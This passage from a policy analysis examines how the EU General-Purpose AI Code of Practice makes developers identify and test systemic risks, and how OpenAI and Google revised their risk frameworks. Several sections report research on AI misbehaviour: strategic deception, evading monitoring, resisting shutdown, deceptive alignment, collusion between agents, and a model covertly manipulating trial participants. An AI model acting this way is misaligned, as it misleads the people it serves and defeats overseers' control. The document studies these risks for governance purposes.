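The company may not drop the risk just because nobody has a good test for it. The chairs deleted assessability as a criterion in March 2025, and the chapter's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Under the recitals, signatories should also consider how quickly people are adopting models. If in doubt, signatories should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm, so a company that had already reported several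 deaths would find it hard to dismiss the risk on a technicality.

If the company drops the risk, it doesn't have to write scenarios, run targeted tests or set limits for it, but it must still describe its identification process in the Model Report. The Code doesn't expressly require it to explain each rejected candidate, though the AI Office can ask for records of key decisions. If the company keeps the risk, it might write one scenario about a lonely teenager who talks to the model every night for months, and another about a companion app designed to prolong conversations.

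The Code sets out these duties, but its text can't show how companies carry them out. One company might interview psychologists for months before rejecting a risk, while another might reject it after an afternoon of searching the web. The second company would probably fall short of the Code's standard that research be appropriate to the risk, but outsiders might never find out.

Templates could also lead developers to consider fewer risks. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework, drawn mainly from the Code, for a hypothetical developer "aiming to address potential catastrophic risks". METR warns that the framework may not fully adhere to the Code. A company that began with only catastrophes in mind could easily overlook mental health, which the Code requires it to consider.

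### What naming a risk changes

Once a company has identified a risk by either route, the remaining steps are mostly the same. It must evaluate the model, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff. It must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It may release the model only if it finds each identified risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. An identified mental-health risk can therefore block a release just as a weapons risk can.

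Naming a risk in the Code matters most at the identification stage, because a signatory can't reject a specified risk. Naming also limits how the signatory may judge whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, each specified risk must have risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, a signatory might set one tier at finding common types of software flaw and a higher one at attacking a well-defended network without human help.

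For any other identified risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Tiers may be unsuitable for mental health risks, because the harm depends on who uses the model and for how long, as well as on the model's abilities. The company could instead set a maximum rate of harmful replies in long, simulated conversations with distressed users. It would have to justify both the criterion and the limit.

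Collusion between AI agents is another plausible case. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, assessed collusion but set no threshold for it. The report's reason was that the danger arises from a combination of elements, including people and society, which a threshold based on a model's capabilities can't fully represent.

This flexibility also limits what companies must forecast. A framework must forecast when a model will pass the highest risk tier reached so far, but only for risks that have tiers. If a company judges risks to mental health by other criteria, it doesn't have to forecast when those risks will increase.

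Companies set these limits themselves, for both named and unnamed risks. CSET thought that setting the limits in advance would stop companies from relaxing them just before a release. That is somewhat optimistic, because a signatory can revise its framework. But it must send the AI Office the new version, with an explanation of the changes, within five business days of approving it, so the office would at least see a late relaxation.

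### A compromise between AI safety and fundamental rights

Hacker and colleagues describe the final list as a compromise, at least for now. In their account, one side in the negotiations wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, the usual concern of AI safety. The other wanted equal attention for risks such as those to fundamental rights, which may be more likely to harm people now, though covering them would make companies' costs harder to predict. The final list's five types of risk include risks to fundamental rights, while its four specified risks come largely from AI safety.

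This description fits the text, but the compromise is lopsided because signatories only have to consider risks to fundamental rights as candidates. Hacker and colleagues call the absence of these risks from the specified list a significant gap.

They also examine whether three unlisted risks meet the Act's definition. They find mixed evidence on discrimination. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. If they are right, a signatory that follows the process properly should end up assessing discrimination even though the list omits it.

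Hacker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about environmental damage, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy, particularly those that "reason" at length before answering. Hallucination is a harder case, because a fault that becomes rarer as models improve doesn't look specific to the best ones. One study they cite found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, though both models are now old. The best remaining argument is that advanced models make false statements more convincing, so people are more likely to act on them. Hacker and colleagues consider this a narrow basis at best.

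Their reading of the Code is sometimes too generous. Appendix 1.3 lists hallucination only as a possible source of risk. A company has to consider it in the analysis, but may find that it leads to no systemic risk. They write instead that the Code recognises hallucination as a potential systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce.

They would prefer to change the Act so that it defines systemic risk separately from which companies have duties, much as the Act's negotiators argued in March 2025. This would also address what they call a "moving target problem". Under the current definition, a model can lose its systemic-risk status when better models appear, even if its dangers and uses haven't changed.

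### How the list applies to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or payment software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent is legally a system, not a model. If a firm builds an agent on another company's model, the firm and the model's provider have separate duties, and the Safety and Security Chapter covers only the model provider's. The paper also reports that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

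The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to evaluate a model in conditions that match its expected use, including the tools it will have. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this approach comparatively comprehensive for agents. They find loss of control the most relevant of the specified risks to agents that fail to do what their users intended, while the other three cover many ways criminals could misuse agents.

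Gardhouse and colleagues' main doubt concerns problems that develop gradually. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Anthropic later improved the system, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These losses were trivial, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the researchers could not have foreseen all the ways customers would derail the agent. A signatory would face the same difficulty when writing scenarios for an agent that does more important work.

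Safeguards have a similar weakness. A company can often block a single request for help with a weapon, but harm that emerges from a long series of innocent-looking steps is harder to notice. Outside evaluations at set intervals may also miss misuse that unfolds over months.

Groups of agents also make risks harder to identify. Appendix 1.3 mentions collusion, poor coordination and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of risk, but none of the four specified risks focuses on such interactions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) collected examples from earlier research and developed two new scenarios, about smart electricity grids and social welfare. It found that interacting agents can create systemic risks in widely different ways. A company can test several copies of its own model together, but it can't easily test them with every rival model they will encounter after release.

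The condition about high-impact capabilities causes difficulties here too. Gardhouse and colleagues cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise profit margins. These were not advanced general-purpose models, so under the strictest reading a signatory could dismiss collusion as an older problem. Under the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, the signatory would have to consider whether advanced models make collusion significantly worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* suggests that they may, since it found that the potential for collusion rises with capability.

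### How far the open-ended search binds signatories

Signatories must carry out the open-ended search, but Hacker and colleagues doubt whether companies and the AI Office will in practice consider discrimination, hallucination or environmental damage, because the Code clearly concentrates on the four specified risks.

Legal uncertainty makes it easier to defend leaving a risk out. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on these models. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". A company that rejects a risk on a reasonable reading is therefore hard to accuse of bad faith, but it could still be wrong about the law. Article 55 requires it to assess its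 model's systemic risks regardless of which risks the Code's process identifies, and the EU's courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

Companies that run very large online platforms or search engines may have another argument when they build models into these services, whose risks they already have to assess under the Digital Services Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests presuming that they have met their corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. That law covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public well-being, so the presumption could apply to many of the subjects that the Code leaves to the open-ended search. Hacker and colleagues argue that the presumption can work only if companies assess the model and the platform together, because a platform's recommendations can spread a model's biased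 output to millions of people.

The Commission can give companies some incentive to search seriously for risks. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), a legal analysis of the second draft, notes that the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets fines. A company that searched conscientiously but still missed a risk might therefore pay a smaller fine.

The Act also allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" within the EU, but doesn't define the term. The same analysis compares this power with German labour law, under which the state can extend an agreement between employers and unions to a whole industry. On that interpretation, the Commission could make the Code binding on every provider. Meta, which refused to sign, would then have to assess the four specified risks and carry out the open-ended search, but it could reject other candidate risks as freely as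 signatories can.

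## Whether existing tests can measure the listed risks

In December 2024 the chairs treated providers' ability to assess a risk as a reason to list it, but they published no review of the assessment methods. Several research teams have since examined what the available tests measure.

### What popular benchmarks cover

The most familiar tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Bench-2-CoP*, published in August 2025, covers six of them. Five are among those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in their public documents, and the sixth is a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

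A language model then labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities from the Code that the question tested. The researchers used 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than in the Code's final text. To check the labelling, experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation first labelled 597 questions and compared three models' answers with their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

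Those are good scores, but they mostly reflect the common labels. The model labelled only 17 questions in the whole collection as being about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, so the experts' sample probably contained none, and the model's accuracy on them is unknown. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would still be under 0.1% of the questions.

The model labelled about 105,000 questions as tests of hallucination, 56,000 as tests of discriminatory bias and 36,000 as tests of reliability. It found 31 on offensive cyber capabilities and five on autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, or collusion with other AI systems.

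The researchers also added up the labels they considered relevant to each of the four specified risks:

| Specified risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | What the questions mostly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination and bias; 642 test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendencies to cause harm or break the law; 17 test the capabilities themselves |
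| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Tendency to break the law; 31 test offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment, mainly through exam questions about ethical theories |

The figure for manipulation is misleading. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. But a model that gets a history question wrong isn't strategically distorting anyone's beliefs. The total also counts a question twice if it has two of the relevant labels. The 642 questions that test manipulation directly are about 0.3% of the collection, so popular benchmarks hardly cover any of the four risks.

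Existing tests cover bias much better, although 96% of the bias questions come from a single benchmark, BBQ. If the chairs had used the number of public test questions to judge whether a risk could be assessed, discrimination would have had a stronger case for inclusion than any risk they kept.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. The researchers left out coding tests because they saw little direct connection with safety, although writing code is part of cyber offence. They also left out a test from SecureBio, which develops evaluations of biological threats, even though they had found that both OpenAI and Anthropic used it.

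### Public tests chosen to fit the four risks

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for public benchmarks that fit the Code's four risks. They used the MIT Risk Repository, a database of AI risks, to link each benchmark to particular harms and each harm to one of the four risks. They kept the 19 benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence and tested 18 models from nine companies on 1,188 items from them.

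Models may have seen public questions during training, so the scores exclude answers to the original wording. The team reworded each question in several ways, such as by making a formal request casual, and also placed each one in an invented work setting with documents and earlier messages. Where a benchmark had no fixed answers, two language models graded the responses, and they agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

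Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average, 89.9, and Mistral Small 4 the lowest, 44.8. When the team counted only the worst response to each item, their scores fell to 73.2 and 16.2, and every model lost between 14 and 37 points. Compared with the original questions, the invented work settings lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 72 to 52 but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 86 to 91. A developer that reported only its model's average on the published questions could therefore leave out much of the model's bad behaviour.

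The scores for each risk are harder to interpret. On the worst-case measure, seven of the nine companies did worst on harmful manipulation. But in some of the eleven sets of questions behind that score, a model has to rate political leaders, name a country's role models or respond to a mid-century questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes. A poor result may reflect a model's political leanings more than its ability to change anyone's mind. Other sets are closer to the Code's definition, such as one that tests whether a model agrees to persuade someone towards an unethical goal.

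The weapons score averages two benchmarks that can give very different results. Google's models scored 97.2 on HarmBench, which contains direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, and 24.6 on SOSBench, which contains requests for more specific help. The average, about 61, is far from both scores.

The scores for weapons and cyber offence mainly reflect whether a model agrees to help, and give little information about how useful its help would be. One of the cyber benchmarks gives the model criminal tasks without the tools to carry them out. The Code addresses how much a model helps attackers, so a weak model that agrees to everything could be less dangerous than a highly capable one that usually refuses. Dashboard users can adjust for this by giving more weight to a separate measure of general capability, but that measure isn't specific to weapons or hacking.

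The dashboard includes a test of knowledge relevant to weapons. The more of this knowledge a model has, the lower it scores. No company's models scored above 10. The team displays the result but leaves it out of the grades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the general problem saturation, meaning that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once most of them get nearly everything right.

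The loss-of-control score comes from one benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. A model's answers to these questions are weak evidence of what it would do with access to a company's computers. Yet the benchmark makes up a quarter of the overall score, because the four risks have equal weight.

Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that experts could reasonably disagree about which benchmarks match which risks. They don't present the scores as proof of safety or legal compliance. They also found that manipulation was the hardest risk to test with reworded items. A human checker judged that only two thirds of the sampled rewordings for manipulation still tested the same harm, compared with 96% for loss of control. Readers may miss these limits. In a survey of 21 users, only ten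 reported understanding what the scores did not represent.

The two studies' different designs help explain their results. *Bench-2-CoP* counts questions in popular benchmarks without testing any models, while Emmerson and colleagues tested models on benchmarks selected for their relevance. The second study therefore shows that public tests related to weapons and cyber offence exist, even though the popular ones barely cover these subjects. Both studies found that benchmarks cover loss of control poorly.

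### Manipulation in trials with people

Benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring manipulation, because manipulation succeeds only if it changes a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, therefore tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Its nine experiments covered public policy, investment and health supplements.

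Some participants talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For some of them, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. Afterwards, participants gave their views again and chose whether to act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

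In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But the extra tactics often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. A developer that only counts manipulative tactics in a model's output may therefore learn little about how much the model influences people.

Compared with the cards, the model was most effective on investment and least effective on health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. This variation partly supports the unsigned industry paper that asked the chairs to drop manipulation because it depends on the finished product and its users. But Google measured several parts of manipulation for one of its own models, which weakens the paper's claim that developers can't measure it well.

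The Code's entry includes large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, which is more than these experiments could cover. Akbulut and colleagues studied conversations with individuals and did not test the model as a tool for producing propaganda. Ethical rules also prevented them from causing participants real harm. A developer that repeated the trial for every new model would still have to estimate the effect on an election by other means.

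### Loss of control and its warning signs

Researchers can't safely let a model escape human control to find out whether it would, so they look for warning signs such as deception or resistance to shutdown. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged the quality of 19 studies of such signs. Three members of the team rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

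No study got the top rating on the last of these, and many relied on artificial crises or prompts that pushed the model towards bad behaviour. Strategic deception had the most evidence. Six of its seven assessments pointed towards it, but none strongly confirmed it. The two studies of whether models can copy themselves without help reached opposite conclusions. Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so they had little reason to understate the evidence.

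"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, and today's models are much more capable. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to gather realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties responsibly. They also favor testing whether a model deceives people in practice over asking it about itself, which counts against relying on the dashboard's questionnaire.

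In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the warning signs into one forecast. They scored 13 models on 29 tasks that measured harmful motives, dangerous capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect) with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. That is promising, but the team built the simulations from the same factors as the scores, so a close match is less surprising than it would be for real incidents.

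### Tests that the public doesn't see

Developers may test for a risk even if public benchmarks don't cover it. The copy of the chapter titled *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) uses "model evaluations" to mean "a range of methods". These can include red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and private tests whose questions can't leak into training data. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, also lists human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with an AI system to what they can do with ordinary tools such as the internet.

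Uplift studies estimate how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, so they fit the Code's wording on weapons and cyber offence better than refusal tests do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift studies should become standard practice and that current safety testing focuses on other things.

Signatories can also test models in ways that most outsiders can't. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), independent evaluators should get adequate access under the Code, which can include model versions with the fewest safeguards. With those versions, evaluators can look for abilities that a released model's refusals would hide.

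*Bench-2-CoP* acknowledges that companies commission confidential tests from specialists such as METR, but argues that this secrecy is part of the compliance gap because the tests aren't part of any standard public system of accountability. The lack of public scrutiny is a fair complaint, but signatories report to the AI Office, so a company could comply with the Code using tests that nobody else sees.

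### What providers can assess

The chairs' December test required only that providers be able to learn something meaningful about a risk. All four risks probably meet that standard. Uplift studies can assess weapons and cyber offence risks, trials with volunteers can measure some kinds of manipulation, and simulations can reveal warning signs of a loss of control.

The final Code's risk tiers require more from testing, because a company needs tests that can distinguish one level of danger from the next. For loss of control and for manipulation of whole populations, researchers haven't shown that test results predict real harm. Two companies could therefore choose different tests, place similar models in different tiers, and both be able to defend their results. Hugging Face's warning that scientists don't agree on methods still holds for these two risks.

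Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describe safety benchmarks for the four risks as "still in development". They recommend reserving the most rigorous and costly tests for a subset of models. The AI Office is also paying for new tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the office's tender for technical help is worth €9.08 million and is divided into six contracts. Four cover the specified risks, and a fifth covers "sociotechnical risks", which are not on the Code's list.

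In the AI Office's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the work on each risk includes evaluation tools "private to the Commission". Developers would find it harder to train models to pass tests they haven't seen, and the AI Office could use the same test on several companies' models. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it was part of the consortium awarded the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The research organisation FAR.AI, which leads the consortium, wrote in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would supply threat models and benchmarks, and assess frontier models itself.

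## Developers' risk lists before and after the Code

The Code commits companies to assess harmful manipulation and loss of control, even though researchers still lack good tests for either. Companies' published policies show how far they have adopted this commitment. The most useful comparison is between OpenAI, which stopped tracking manipulation in April 2025, and Google, which started that September.

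### Who signed and who refused

The Commission named the first signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties took effect. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among them. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) also listed Anthropic and xAI, and reported that Meta had declined to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline, although the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

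By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which develop some of the best-known general-purpose models
- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER

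xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It therefore has the same commitments on systemic risk as the others, but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek is on the list.

The list of signatories has become shorter since the first day. An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's page still included the company Accexible, which no longer appeared by September. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission gives no reasons for changes to the list.

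The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and many of the smaller signatories probably have no such models, so a signature doesn't prove that a company tracks any risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks. Seven of them signed the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other five are G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA. Mistral signed the whole Code but is not among the twelve.

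Meta is therefore a poor control case. It has a framework, as most large signatories do, but companies whose policies already resembled the Code had less to lose by signing. If signatories now track more risks than Meta, that could be because of the Code or because more cautious companies chose to sign.

### When the Code deserves the credit

A company can add a risk to its list for many reasons. An addition can be attributed to the Code only if the risk was not on the list before the Code, is on it now, and was added for reasons clearly linked to the Code. That link can be the company's own explanation, or timing that nothing else explains.

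The comparison needs two "before" dates, 14 November 2024, when the chairs published the first draft, and July 2025, when the final text came out. No company could have copied a draft before the first date. By July, companies had known the names of the four risks for four months and could have added one early, a change that a comparison starting then would miss.

This rule probably understates the Code's effect. A company might have wanted to drop a risk and kept it only because of the Code, and its documents would show no change.

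How a company lists a risk also matters. If it sets a threshold, it has to test its models for that risk and act when a model reaches the threshold, neither of which it may do if it only names the risk. A risk in a company's global policy matters more than one in a document written to satisfy particular laws, because the company could drop that document as soon as the laws changed.

| Developer and date | Document | Risks with thresholds or tiers | Risks named without them |
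|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | Preparedness Framework (beta), global | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; persuasion; model autonomy | – |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2, global | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological; long-range autonomy; underperforming on tests; self-replication; undermining safeguards |
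| OpenAI, 2026 | Preparedness Framework, version 2, global | As in July 2025 | As in July 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework, for EU and California law | Biological and chemical; cyber; loss of control | Nuclear and radiological; harmful manipulation |
| Google, November 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 1.0, global | Autonomy; biosecurity; cyber; AI research | – |
| Google, July 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 2.0, global | Weapons and cyber misuse; AI research; deceptive alignment (exploratory) | – |
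| Google, 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, global | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | – |

In 2026 both companies cover roughly the Code's four risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the four as the categories it "currently" addresses. Google DeepMind writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it continues to look for other domains where severe risks might arise. Neither company's public framework includes a fifth systemic risk, whether or not its open-ended search has found one. Discrimination, privacy and public mental health are missing from both lists, although both companies do some work on such problems under other policies.

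OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk may be one reason its list has only four risks. The definition covers foreseeable risks of "severe harm", including harm that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Those figures come from California law. Discrimination harms people through thousands of separate decisions, so it would rarely look like a single incident. OpenAI says it also uses "systemic" in the AI Act's sense, which covers fundamental rights, so the figures alone should not exclude discrimination. But a team that started with those figures could easily overlook discrimination.

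### OpenAI drops persuasion, then names manipulation

OpenAI tracked persuasion from the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta published in December 2023. It planned to rate the risk in each tracked category before and after applying safeguards, so it had a scale for persuasion almost a year before the chairs published a draft of the Code.

OpenAI removed the category on 15 April 2025. Five weeks earlier, the chairs' third draft of the Code had named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI had contributed to the Code, so it presumably knew this when it made the opposite choice.

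OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking a risk. The AI capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must also be harm that nobody could cause with older tools, and it must be either immediate or infeasible to remedy.

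OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria, citing its definition of severe harm in particular. It argued that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It would rely instead on its ban on using its products for political manipulation, investigations of influence operations, and work to label where online content comes from. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risks.

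Several of OpenAI's criteria resemble the tests in the chairs' second draft, which also included whether providers could assess a risk and whether its harm would be fast or irreversible. But the chairs listed manipulation while OpenAI dropped it, most likely because they measured harm differently. OpenAI counted deaths and economic damage, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights and society as a whole. Under the Act, winning an election through mass deception can be a grave harm even if no one dies.

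OpenAI restored manipulation to its risk list on 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework also covers cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI states that the document serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. It also serves as the framework that California requires.

OpenAI's wording confirms the link, because its descriptions of the cyber and weapons risks follow Appendix 1.4 of the Code almost phrase by phrase, including the tests of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" and significantly increasing the potential impact. OpenAI's entry on manipulation therefore meets all three parts of the rule when measured from July 2025.

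The change looks much smaller when measured from November 2024, because OpenAI was tracking persuasion then and had a scale for it. The new document has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. Under harmful manipulation, OpenAI writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but doesn't define a tier. It calls its approach "exploratory" on the grounds that manipulation is so new as an area of systemic risk, although it had previously tracked persuasion for 16 months. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation.

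The Code requires tiers for each of the four systemic risks, but OpenAI's public summary gives no level of manipulative ability at which the company would hold back a model. This doesn't prove a breach, because the version that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may contain more.

OpenAI also defines the risk more narrowly than the Code does. Its entry mentions distorting behaviour but not beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The Code would clearly cover a chatbot that gradually changed a minister's beliefs in private conversation, but OpenAI's description would fit that case poorly.

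OpenAI's reasoning has hardly changed since it dropped persuasion. In 2026 it still argues that system-level safeguards, such as monitoring after release, deal with manipulation better than testing a model before release. An unsigned industry paper made a similar argument in 2025 when it asked the chairs to remove manipulation from the list. If new research had changed OpenAI's mind, it would naturally have recorded that in its Preparedness Framework, which still doesn't track persuasion. The Code's requirement is therefore the best explanation for OpenAI's entry on manipulation.

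When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The new framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. Because of the Code, OpenAI covers manipulation in the new framework, but not in the Preparedness Framework itself.

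On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers, OpenAI gave a fuller account of how it follows the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). The company stresses that it had tested models, published reports on them and brought in outside experts "for years". It points readers to both frameworks and uses cybersecurity as its example of governance in practice, but doesn't mention manipulation. A company has an interest in presenting new legal duties as things it already did, but the documents support this claim for cyber offence.

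### Google adds manipulation to its global policy

Google's first framework, published in May 2024, did not include manipulation. Its summary lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The next version, published in February 2025, covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals (Google DeepMind, 2025). That version was in force when the Commission published the Code.

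On 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the Code was published and seven weeks after the first signatures, Google added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. This is Google's term for a level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company acts. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a model that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts, causing harm on a severe scale. Google's list did not include this risk at either of the earlier dates, but it is unclear whether the Code led Google to add it.

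Flynn and colleagues don't mention the Code. They write that the addition builds on Google's own research into how generative AI manipulates people, and on work with experts in industry, academia and government. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has a footnote listing what informed it. The footnote includes British government guidance, frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, technical reports from an industry body, and Anthropic's page on complying with California law, but not the Code.

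The wording, however, suggests that the Code had an influence. "Harmful manipulation" was the chairs' name for this risk from March 2025. The September announcement also warns of models that interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, and the Code describes loss of control with the same three verbs in the same order. Version 3.1 has more wording in common with the EU texts. It uses the AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities" and tells staff to consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its tools, access and surroundings allow it to do), which are the Code's three headings for sources of risk. It also calls its final step "risk acceptance determination", as the Code does.

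The Code very probably influenced how Google described its process. So many matches in vocabulary are hard to attribute to chance, and Google had signed the Code, which required it to assess manipulation. The shared words could still have other origins, since the chairs drew on research and company practice and some of the words were in use before the Code. It is less certain that the Code also caused Google to add manipulation as a risk, because the company's own research programme could have led it to do so anyway.

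There is good evidence for that programme. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios in 2025 that the company had developed a new set of evaluations for manipulation, some of them involving people (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*). In March 2026 the company's researchers published the trials with 10,101 participants. Studies that large take time to plan and run, so some of the work may well have begun before the Code was final. Google's addition therefore gets at most partial credit under the strict rule.

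Even so, Google's change went further than OpenAI's, because Google's framework sets a threshold for manipulation and is the company's global policy. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal post by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had published separate documents for EU and California law, while Google appeared not to have. The post tentatively supports the single document. One advantage is that a risk Google adds for European reasons then applies to its frontier models everywhere.

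Google's threshold is still provisional. Google DeepMind (2026) called it "exploratory", the same word OpenAI uses. The April update added lower levels for weapons risks and for models that can evade oversight, to catch harm that is significant but not yet severe. It did not add one for manipulation, so a model that could sway many people without reaching the highest level would trigger no special response under the framework.

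### The other three risks

The Code had little to do with cyber offence being on the two companies' lists. Both had thresholds for it in November 2024 and have kept them. OpenAI's top cyber tier under the Code repeats the "Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and the tier below is close to the "High" threshold.

Copying its old thresholds soon caused OpenAI a problem. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has the same wording, so Astra has reached that tier too. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI needs a fourth tier, unless the confidential version of its framework already has one.

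In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked categories, arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. The Code led OpenAI to restore the full label of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in its 2026 document. But OpenAI repeats the argument about secrecy there, and the two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, so the document still gives no way to measure nuclear or radiological danger.

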